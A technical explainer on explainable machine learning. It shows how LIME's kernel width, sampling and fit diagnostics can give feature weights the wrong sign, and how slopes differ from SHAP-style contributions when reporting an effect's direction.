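With binning off, LIME's weight for a variable converges to the average of the model's slope over the neighbourhood. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simplified LIME that draws its cases from a normal distribution centred on the explained case and gives them equal influence. Its weights converge to the same values as SmoothGrad, which averages a neural network's slopes at random points around the case. In tests on small networks trained on three data sets, 100 generated cases were enough for the two methods to agree closely.

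The proof uses Stein's lemma, a property of normal distributions. Suppose the generated values z of one variable have mean m̃, variance s̃² and a normal density h. The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of z and f(z) divided by the variance of z. Because the derivative of a normal density is h′(z) = −(z − m̃)h(z) / s̃², the covariance is

Cov(z, f(z)) = ∫ (z − m̃) f(z) h(z) dz = −s̃² ∫ f(z) h′(z) dz = s̃² ∫ f′(z) h(z) dz.

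Finally, integrating by parts and dividing by s̃² gives ∫ f′(z) h(z) dz, the average of the model's derivative. With several independent columns, the same holds for each column's weight. If the output changes in jumps, as a random forest's does, each jump contributes its height times the density at that point to the average.

The Python package doesn't give all cases equal influence, but the result still applies. Its kernel, √exp(−d² / σ²), equals exp(−d² / 2σ²) and has the shape of a normal density, so the weighted cases again follow a normal distribution, as in Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for bins. If x is the explained case's standardised value, the mean and variance are

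m̃ = x / (1 + σ²) and s̃² = σ² / (1 + σ²).

The mean m̃ lies between 0 and x because the package centres the generated cases on the mean of the data by default. As the kernel width σ grows, m̃ approaches 0 and s̃² approaches 1, wherever the explained case lies. The weight then describes the average slope over the whole data set.

### A curve that falls in the middle

The output of the model f(z) = z³ − 1.5z on standardised data rises up to z = −0.71, falls until z = +0.71 and then rises again. For a case at x = 0.5, the derivative is 3 × 0.25 − 1.5 = −0.75. The output is −0.625, compared with 0 at the mean, so the slope and the contribution are both negative.

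The average of the derivative over the neighbourhood is

weight = 3(m̃² + s̃²) − 1.5.

With one column, the default width is 0.75 and the weight is 3(0.32² + 0.36) − 1.5 = −0.11. The default width grows with the square root of the number of columns, so adding columns that the model ignores changes the weight:

| Columns | Default width σ | m̃ | s̃² | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
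| 2 | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.53 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.08 | 0.85 | +1.06 |

With two or more columns, the weight is positive for every case, although the model's slope is negative for 52% of them. The extra columns matter only because they widen the kernel. For the case at 0.5, the weight is negative at kernel widths below 0.84 and positive above that, regardless of how many irrelevant columns there are.

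Even the square root in the package's kernel can change the sign of the weight. The formula in the original LIME paper has no square root, and with that formula the same width of 1.06 would give a weight of −0.11 instead of +0.25.

SLDS LMU found a similar reversal in a simulation with the R version of LIME. A random forest had learned a wavy relationship between one variable and the outcome, and its predictions fell by about 4.5 per unit near the case being explained. LIME recovered this slope at a kernel width of 0.08, but at a width of 2 the weight was +0.64 on average.

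### Why multiplying by the value doesn't help

Multiplying a weight by the standardised value turns a slope into a contribution if the model is linear. In the cubic example, the products are −0.06, +0.13 and +0.53 for one, two and ten columns, while the true change from the mean is −0.625. Because the standardised value, 0.5, is positive, a weight with the wrong sign gives a contribution with the wrong sign.

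An exact local slope can also give the wrong sign. At x = 1, the derivative of the same model is +1.5, but the output is −0.5, which is below the output at the mean. Multiplying the slope by the value gives +1.5, although the contribution should be negative. The curve is rising at x = 1, but it has fallen overall since the mean, and the contribution depends on that overall change. If the data are normally distributed, this affects about a quarter of cases, those between 0.71 and 1.22 standard deviations from the mean on either side.

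A narrower kernel can therefore correct the sign of a slope, but it can't guarantee the right sign for a contribution.

### Models that switch between rules

A sudden change of rule can have the same effect as a curve. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a model with six variables whose output is x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is at most zero, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. If x₆ is negative for the explained case, small changes to x₃ don't affect the prediction. But x₆ is positive in many of the generated cases, so x₃ gets a weight anyway.

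Amoukou and Brunel checked how often the two variables with the largest weights were the two the model was using. The share was 53% for LIME, hardly better than the 50% for a global method that doesn't distinguish between cases. Their own method, R-LOCO, reached 97%. It measures how much worse the predictions become without each variable, groups the cases for which the same variables matter, and reports an average for each group. These figures don't measure whether the signs were correct, because Amoukou and Brunel used only the absolute size of each score. They also ran LIME with its default settings, which include binning.

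In another test, they multiplied x₁ to x₄ by 0, 2, 0 and 5 and found that LIME gave nonzero weights to x₁ and x₃. They present this as the same failure, but with those multipliers the model never uses x₁ or x₃, so averaging over the wrong cases can't explain the nonzero weights. Either the weights are random variation, or the paper misstates the multipliers.

Another of their models shows more clearly how a switch can affect the sign. It outputs x₂ if x₁ is at least zero and −x₂ otherwise. They give it as an example that basic R-LOCO can't handle, because squaring the change in the prediction removes the sign that distinguishes the two rules. They suggest adding the signed change.

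On standardised data, LIME's weight for x₂ is the share of influence from cases under the first rule minus the share from cases under the second. When the switch is at zero, the sign is always right because m̃ is on the same side of zero as the case being explained. Suppose instead that the switch is at x₁ = 1 and the case is at x₁ = 1.5, where the model's slope for x₂ is +1. With two columns and the default width, m̃ is only 0.71, which is on the wrong side of the switch, and 66% of the influence comes from cases under the other rule. The weight is therefore 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.31 (calculated from the unrounded shares).

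### How often a different width changes the sign

These examples are artificial, and there is less evidence on real data. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit data set, which has 1,000 cases and 20 variables. They then explained the remaining cases with LIME at two kernel widths, the median distance between two cases and half that distance. Between the two widths, 20% of the weights changed sign.

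Amoukou and Brunel describe this as a slight modification of the width, but halving it is a large change. It is also unclear how many of the reversals the change in width caused. If the 20 columns were unrelated standardised numbers, the median distance would be about 6.3, and the variance s̃² would be 0.98 at the first width and 0.91 at the second. Both neighbourhoods would cover almost the whole data set, so the average slopes should differ little unless they are close to zero. Amoukou and Brunel don't report how many signs change when LIME runs twice at the same width, which would show how much of the 20% is chance. They also don't say whether binning was on.

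Chance is most likely to change the sign of a weight near zero. In the cubic example with one column, the weight of −0.11 has a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 between runs with 5,000 generated cases, so its sign is reliable. With 500 cases, the standard deviation is about 0.07 and the weight is positive in about 4% of runs. A column that the model ignores has a true weight of zero, so its sign is random however many cases LIME generates.

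Repeating LIME with a different random seed takes little compute and can find weights whose sign changes from run to run. It doesn't reveal a sign that is wrong because of the neighbourhood. With two columns, the weight for the cubic variable approaches +0.25 as LIME generates more cases, so the wrong sign only becomes more consistent.

### Sampling around the case

Turning on `sample_around_instance` corrects the sign in the switching example. The generated cases are now centred at x₁ = 1.5, cases under the correct rule have 75% of the influence, and the weight becomes +0.51.

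In the cubic example it makes matters worse:

| Columns | Weight, centred on the mean | Weight, centred on the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.84 |
| 10 | +1.06 | +1.80 |

Sampling around the case changes the centre of the generated cases but leaves their spread at one standard deviation. Centring them on 0.5 produces more cases above 0.71, where the curve rises steeply. The kernel width now has to be below 0.58 for the weight to be negative, whereas before it only had to be below 0.84. Sampling around the case is therefore reliable only when the neighbourhood is also small.

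A better solution is to generate the cases close to the explained one, as s-LIME does. With a standard deviation of 0.3 around x = 0.5 and equal influence for every case, the weight in the cubic example is 3(0.25 + 0.09) − 1.5 = −0.48. Irrelevant columns don't change this number, and every generated case contributes to the fit. SLDS LMU attributes many of LIME's problems with tabular data to its global sampling.

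Someone still has to choose the spread. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how much the weights can differ between two nearby cases, and halving the spread doubles that limit. But in their experiments, a smaller spread made the explanations stabilise sooner. The limit describes the worst case, and their networks may have been smooth enough that the weights differed by much less.

### Narrower kernels

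Users of the standard package can reduce the kernel width instead, but this leaves fewer rows with much influence on the fit, and the loss grows quickly with the number of columns. Suppose the cubic example has ten columns and the explained case is at the mean of the nine irrelevant ones. The 5,000 weighted rows are then equivalent to about 4,400 equally weighted rows at the default width of 2.37, but only about 28 at a width of 0.5.

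The ridge penalty is then no longer negligible. At a width of 0.5, the generated cases have a total influence of about 1.4, little more than the explained case's own influence of 1. The average slope over this neighbourhood is −0.42, but the penalty shrinks the weight to roughly −0.1. When the columns are independent, the penalty alone doesn't reverse a sign, but it moves the weight closer to zero, and the small number of influential cases adds noise.

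SLDS LMU measured this trade-off with a simulated outcome that rises by 5 per unit of x₁ until x₁ = 5 and then stays flat. LIME recovered the right slope at kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below 0.1, the weights varied greatly over 100 runs, and above 0.7 they approached the average of the two slopes. The range of good widths was narrower for a more complicated curve.

The chapter suggests using the smallest width that still gives stable weights. It then describes a search for such widths in a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., based on which three variables LIME selected in repeated runs. For some days, the explanation seemed stable and local. For many others, the selection was unstable at small widths, and once it became stable, it was the same as for the whole data set. The reason couldn't be determined without knowing the true slopes.

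### Why a high R² is not enough

It seems natural to trust the signs when the surrogate's R² is high. In the cubic example, R² doesn't track the sign at all:

| Kernel width | Weight | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.66 | 63% |
| 0.5 | −0.42 | 18% |
| 0.75 | −0.11 | 1% |
| 1.06 | +0.25 | 3% |
| 2.37 | +1.06 | 20% |

A user who compared R² across only the last three widths would choose 2.37, which gives the most misleading weight. Each R² measures fit in a different neighbourhood, and a line can fit the overall trend better than it fits a bend.

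An R² of 20% would at least make a careful reader suspicious. But R² can be high when a sign is wrong, because it is one number for all the variables together. Add a second variable with a strong linear effect:

f = z₁³ − 1.5z₁ + 5z₂.

With two columns and the default width, the surrogate has the correct slope of +5 for z₂ and again has a weight of +0.25 for z₁. Its R² is 92%, since most of the variation comes from z₂. Replacing the z₁ weight with −0.75, the model's true slope at the case, lowers R² to 88%. Least squares produces the wrong sign here because the positive weight fits the neighbourhood as a whole better.

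Another check is to compare the surrogate's prediction for the explained case with the model's. A large gap is a good reason to distrust the explanation. In the original cubic example with ten columns, the surrogate predicts +0.53 and the model predicts −0.625. But the two predictions can agree even when the sign of a weight is wrong. For a case at the mean, both are exactly 0, while the weight is +1.05 and the model's slope is −1.5.

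A very small kernel also makes the fit look good because, as SLDS LMU points out, many different lines fit extremely well when the neighbourhood contains little more than the case being explained.

### LINEX and consistent signs

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) addresses unstable signs in explanations used to advise people affected by a decision. If one loan applicant is advised to earn more and a very similar applicant is advised to earn less, at least one of the explanations is probably useless.

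The LINEX method generates several neighbourhoods for the same case and looks for weights that suit all of them. Each neighbourhood has its own set of coefficients, each between −γ and +γ, and the sets are added together to give the final weights. LINEX adjusts one set at a time so that the sum fits that set's neighbourhood as well as possible, and stops when no further adjustment improves the fit.

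Suppose there is one variable and two neighbourhoods, and the best slope is −1 in the first neighbourhood and +2 in the second. The first coefficient falls to −γ and the second rises to +γ, so the weight is zero. If the best slopes are instead +1 and +2, and γ is at least 0.5, the second coefficient again rises to +γ but the first settles at 1 − γ, so the weight is +1. LINEX therefore tends to drop a variable whose slope changes sign nearby, and otherwise to report the slope closer to zero.

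Dhurandhar and colleagues also propose a measure of how consistent the signs are, which they call unidirectionality. For m explanations of d variables, it is

Υ = (1 / md) · Σᵢ |Σⱼ sgn(wⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)|,

where wⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the weight of variable i in explanation j, and sgn is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The explanations can come from repeated runs for one case or from several similar cases. If a variable's weight is positive in eight of ten explanations and negative in two, the variable scores |8 − 2| / 10 = 0.6. The measure is the average over all variables, with a maximum of 1.

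Dhurandhar and colleagues report that LINEX gave much better explanations than LIME on tables, images and text when both used random neighbourhoods. In some cases LINEX came close to methods that generate realistic neighbours, which usually take a lot of computation. LINEX's weights differed less between similar cases than LIME's did, and its predictions matched the model's about as well.

But a sign can be the same in every run and still be wrong. In the cubic example with two columns, LIME gives the variable a positive weight in almost every run, so the variable scores 1 even though the model's slope is negative. LINEX would also give it a positive weight if all its neighbourhoods were as wide as LIME's default. If one of them were narrow enough to show the negative slope, LINEX would give the variable a weight of zero. The user would then not see a wrong sign, but would also not learn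 that the variable lowers the prediction by 0.625.

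## How to report the direction of a variable's effect

It helps to know what the reader wants to find out before explaining a prediction. A slope shows what would happen to the prediction if a value rose, but explaining whether the value raised or lowered the prediction requires a contribution and a named reference value.

People who see only one of these numbers tend to use it to answer both questions. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people without machine learning training a chart of SHAP contributions to a credit applicant's score. They generally understood whether each value had raised or lowered the score, but four also used the signs to work out how the score would change if a value rose. One reasoned that negative contributions meant the values were low and had to go up, which is true only if the slopes are positive. The usual mistake with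 LIME is the reverse, reading a slope as a contribution.

### One patient, two sentences

Suppose that the surrogate for the 35-year-old heart-disease patient has three variables and binning is off. Risks are in percentage points.

| | Age | Blood pressure | Weekly exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's value | 35 years | 145 mmHg | 1 hour |
| Reference (mean) | 50 years | 130 mmHg | 3 hours |
| Standard deviation | 10 years | 15 mmHg | 2 hours |
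| Standardised value | −1.5 | +1 | −1 |
| LIME weight | +4 | +3 | −2 |
| Contribution | −6 | +3 | +2 |

A report can put the two numbers for age into words like this:

- **Slope:** If the patient were a year older and nothing else changed, her predicted risk would be about 0.4 points higher.
- **Contribution:** Compared with being 50, the average age, being 35 lowers her predicted risk by about 6 points.

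The first sentence gives the slope in the variable's original units (the weight divided by the standard deviation) because few readers think in standard deviations. "Age increases the risk" would be a poor substitute for either sentence, since readers couldn't tell which of the two it meant.

### Converting LIME's weights

With binning off, the conversion for a numerical variable is

contribution = wⱼ · zⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ.

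In the Python package, the weights are in `local_exp` and the standardised values are in `scaled_row`. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) also defines a variable's LIME attribution as its weight multiplied by its value. This formula doesn't subtract a mean, so the reference value is zero unless the values are already standardised.

The contributions must add up to the surrogate's prediction minus its intercept. If the intercept for this patient is 20% and the surrogate predicts 19%, the contributions of −6, +3 and +2 percentage points are consistent, because they add up to −1. A different total usually means that someone multiplied the weights by values in the wrong unit. The check only covers the arithmetic, not how closely the surrogate matches the black-box model. If the black-box model predicts 27%, the surrogate is 8 points too low, and the report should mention this gap.

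For a different reference value r, the variable's contribution is wⱼ · (xⱼ − r) / sⱼ. Relative to age 30, the patient's age contributes 4 × 5/10 = +2 points instead of −6. The starting point also changes, to the 12% that the surrogate predicts for a 30-year-old with average blood pressure and exercise. Adding the contributions of the three variables gives 12 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 19%.

Categorical and binned columns need no conversion, because their weights already compare the case with other categories or ranges. Multiplying a category's weight by the share of cases outside that category gives a comparison with the average case instead. In the earlier swimming pool example, this turns the weight of +50 into a contribution of +49.

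When a measurement is imprecise, the sign of its contribution may be uncertain even if the slope is exact. Wang, Zhang and Lim carry the measurement's uncertainty into the contribution. If the patient's blood pressure is 145 ± 20 mmHg, it contributes between −1 and +7 points. In their user study, people who were shown this uncertainty understood the system better but took more time.

### Why SHAP avoids this error

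SHAP returns contributions directly. For a set S of variables, it keeps their values from the explained case, fills in the other variables from reference data and averages the model's outputs. Call this average v(S). As Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) explain in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, the Shapley value of variable j is

φⱼ = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

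The sum runs over every set S of variables that doesn't contain j. Here d is the number of variables, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula averages the effect of adding variable j over all sets of variables that could already be present.

In a linear model with independent variables, this effect is always the same. Before SHAP adds variable j, the variable's term in the model averages bⱼmⱼ, and afterwards it is bⱼxⱼ. The other terms don't change. Every difference in the sum is therefore bⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ), and so is their average:

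φⱼ = bⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ).

This is the slope multiplied by the distance from the mean, and it equals the converted LIME weight. A positive SHAP value means the variable raised this prediction relative to the average prediction.

That average depends on the reference data. If the data include only young patients with a mean age of 30, SHAP gives the 35-year-old's age a contribution of +2 instead of −6. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, cites an experiment with integrated gradients in which changing the reference from zero to the mean reversed the sign for most variables. Sarpong and Commey consider this a fault only if researchers don't state the reference or if they present their result as the only correct one.

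SHAP measures contributions from the model's average output. In a nonlinear model, this can differ from the output for an average case, and the choice of starting point can change a contribution's sign. For example, the model f = z² on standardised data has an average output of 1, but its output at the mean is 0. At z = 0.5 the output is 0.25, so the contribution is −0.75 measured from the average output and +0.25 measured from the output at the mean.

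Correlation can change the sign as well, because there are two ways to fill in missing variables. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known ones, and the conditional version draws only values that are plausible given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only if the variables are independent. The earlier model for area and rooms, f = 3z₁ − z₂ with a correlation of 0.8, shows the difference for a house with average area and one standard deviation more rooms than average:

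| | Area | Rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Conditional SHAP | −1.2 | +0.2 | −1 |

For rooms, the conditional version gives +0.2, the average of the two numbers from the earlier example (+1.4 when the area is unknown and −1 when it is known). For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the interventional version by default and discussing the conditional one when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another.

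SHAP can't replace a slope, however. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP values and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing at showing whether the output rises or falls near a case. Two models can have the same contributions for a case but respond in opposite ways to a small change. The theorem concerns the worst case over all such models, but they also found failures on eight standard data sets. They recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

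### Two tests on the model itself

Two simple tests follow this advice. Neither needs a surrogate.

To find the slope, nudge the variable up and down by a small step δ, leave the others alone, and compute

slope ≈ [f(xⱼ + δ) − f(xⱼ − δ)] / 2δ.

In the cubic example, steps of 0.1 give −0.74, whereas LIME's weight with two columns was +0.25. The step should match a change the reader cares about, such as a year of age or 10 square metres. A very small step is useless for a random forest, whose output is flat almost everywhere. Looking at the two nudges separately also helps, because if both lower the output, the case is at a peak and the variable has no single direction.

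The contribution is the original output minus the output when the reference replaces the value. Lin and colleagues describe three kinds of replacement: a fixed value such as the mean, values drawn from the whole data set, and values drawn from cases that resemble this one in the other variables. The third kind avoids unrealistic combinations but requires a good estimate of how the variables depend on each other.

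Both tests cost very little compared with LIME, which runs the model 5,000 times by default:

| Test | Model runs for d variables | For 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge up and down | 2d + 1 | 41 |
| Replace with one reference value | d + 1 | 21 |
| Replace with 100 drawn values | 100d + 1 | 2,001 |
| Replace every combination of variables | 2ᵈ | 1,048,576 |

The last row is what exact Shapley values require in general, although a faster exact algorithm exists for tree models.

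Replacing one variable at a time is enough if the model adds up separate effects. If variables interact, the answer can depend on which variable one replaces first. Suppose a model predicts these risks:

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 10% | 30% |
| With the drug | 13% | 22% |

The patient has high blood pressure and takes the drug, and the reference is someone with neither. Removing the drug first raises the risk from 22% to 30%, so the drug contributes −8 points. Setting blood pressure to normal first lowers the risk to 13%, and removing the drug then lowers it to 10%, so the drug contributes +3 points. The drug's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, −2.5 points.

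All of these numbers are correct. A doctor deciding whether to stop the drug needs the −8, because the patient's blood pressure is in fact high. The average of −2.5 is useful for dividing up the whole difference from the reference, but it isn't the drug's effect in either order.

One extra run that replaces all the variables at once can reveal interactions of this kind. In a model without interactions, the total change equals the sum of the changes from the single replacements. Here the total change is 22 − 10 = +12, but the single replacements give −8 for the drug and +9 for blood pressure, a sum of +1. The two totals can also be equal by coincidence when variables interact, so a match is weaker evidence than a mismatch.

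Direct tests are also a useful check on explanation methods. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across models of similar accuracy and finds that neither LIME nor SHAP entirely captures the direction of change when a variable moves.

### Which faults each measure repairs

No single number solves every problem with the sign of a LIME weight:

| Fault | Weight × standardised value | SHAP | Nudging | Replacement |
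|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated reference | Yes, uses the mean | Yes, uses the reference data | Needs no reference | Yes, uses the chosen value |
| Mixed scales | Yes | Yes | Only with comparable steps | Yes |
| Same weight for a whole bin | Yes, with binning off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlated variables | No | Depends on the version | No, but small steps stay closer to real cases | Depends on the replacement |
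| Poor local fit | No | Yes, apart from sampling error | Yes | Yes |

The converted weight is therefore a good choice only when the surrogate fits well. PatternLocal is not in the table because it deals only with correlation.

Comparing methods can help too, but only if they measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same variables and reference, and have little sampling error before concluding that they disagree. A slope and a SHAP value don't meet these conditions, so opposite signs don't show that the methods disagree.

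A report can show any real disagreement that remains between explanation methods. In a credit example, *XALIGN* (2026) finds that LIME and TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, both give positive effects to the youngest age ranges and negative effects to several older ones. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, also gives the youngest ranges positive effects, but its effects for the other ranges are close to zero. *XALIGN* recommends presenting ranges where the methods disagree as uncertain instead of forcing them into a single explanation.

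### How people read signed bars

Most readers will see a chart, and the evidence suggests they treat its bars as contributions, whatever the numbers represent. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions. Everyone who saw signed bars added them up, at least roughly. In an online study with 335 people, adding up the bars was also the strategy that best fitted everyone shown signed bars, except those who seemed to answer at random.

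Readers can add up contributions to see whether a prediction is above or below average, but they can't do this with slopes. The weights of the 35-year-old patient add up to +5, which suggests an above-average risk, while her contributions add up to −1. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used a computer model of human reasoning to simulate readers with four explanation methods. The simulated readers did worst with slopes, but this result still needs a test with people.

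LIME's layout is easy to read, which makes the problem worse. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of chart in surveys with 438 people. LIME's layout had the highest comprehension score, 41.2, followed by two SHAP charts with 39.7 and 38.7. The questions included which factors pushed the model towards its decision. Kaufman and colleagues put the same contribution values into every chart that displays such values, so they tested LIME's layout and not its weights. People are likely to read slopes in this layout just as readily as contributions.

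Curves that show how the prediction changes with each variable scored only 23.9 in the same study. The low score is not a reason to avoid them, because the survey's question about direction was about contributions. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, all nine people correctly used such curves to say what would happen if a value rose.

Only one of these studies interviewed people about LIME's own output, and it is older and very small. Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, showed six people LIME charts for a model that predicts whether it will rain in Australia the next day. Three of them knew some machine learning. Only one could say why the model had made its prediction. They rated how well they could interpret the chart at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. After a short explanation of the chart's parts, they rated a second chart at 7.7.

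These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the charts. Kaufman and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.33, between perceived and actual comprehension. Still, all six people Dieber and Kirrane interviewed had a problem that is easy to fix in a report. They had difficulty with the weights because the numbers didn't seem to add up. In one chart, humidity alone had a weight of 0.31 towards rain, although the predicted probability of rain was only 0.21. Dieber and Kirrane concluded that the probability must come from a calculation the user can't see. Because LIME had binned the numerical variables, the weights and the intercept should add up to the surrogate's prediction, but LIME's chart doesn't show the intercept. Five of the six also asked for a legend, titles or a short explanation.

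People who have already misread one number may not correct themselves when shown the right one. Xuan and colleagues' interviewees often kept their original interpretation even when they saw several explanations side by side. An online study with 316 people then tested a chatbot that corrects such misreadings. People who had seen only a contribution chart and a brief note identified 28.7% of the questions that the chart can't answer. This rose to 49.7% if the chatbot had explained what the chart leaves out, and to 65.7% if it had also supplied an explanation that answered the question. These questions covered more than direction, but the result supports printing a warning next to a contribution: "This does not show what would happen if the value rose; see the slope."

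Removing the signs would not prevent misreadings. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a study with 200 people, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that readers of feature-importance charts often inferred things the charts don't show, and tended to be overconfident when they did.

### A checklist for the report

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using attributions should state. Their worked examples cover TreeSHAP and integrated gradients. For the 35-year-old patient and LIME, with invented results, the list could look like this:

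| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Random forest; predicted probability of heart disease for one patient |
| 2. Variables and display | Three numerical columns, binning off; signed contributions in percentage points |
| 3. Reference | Training means: 50 years, 130 mmHg, 3 hours |
| 4. Generated cases | Each column drawn independently from a normal distribution around its mean |
| 5. Sampling design | 5,000 cases, kernel width 1.3 |
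| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Contributions add up to the surrogate's prediction minus its intercept, not necessarily to the model's |
| 7. Random variation | Same signs in 20 runs with different seeds |
| 8. Sanity check | Explanation changes after retraining on shuffled outcomes |
| 9. Fit and stability | Surrogate predicts 19%, model 20%; nudging confirms all three slopes; similar patients get similar weights |
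| 10. Known problems | Age and blood pressure are correlated |

The seventh item matters more for LIME than for methods that don't use random draws. Patel found that rerunning LIME changed its ranking of the variables more than binning the ages did. The eighth is a minimum requirement, because an explanation that stays the same when the model has learned nothing doesn't depend on what the model learned.

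Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal and don't test whether it helps readers. No item requires LIME users to say whether a number is a slope or a contribution, so someone could fill in all ten and still print +4 next to the age of 35 without saying which it is. The second item is the natural place to add this, together with the unit, for example "+0.4 points per year" for the slope and "−6 points compared with age 50" for the contribution.
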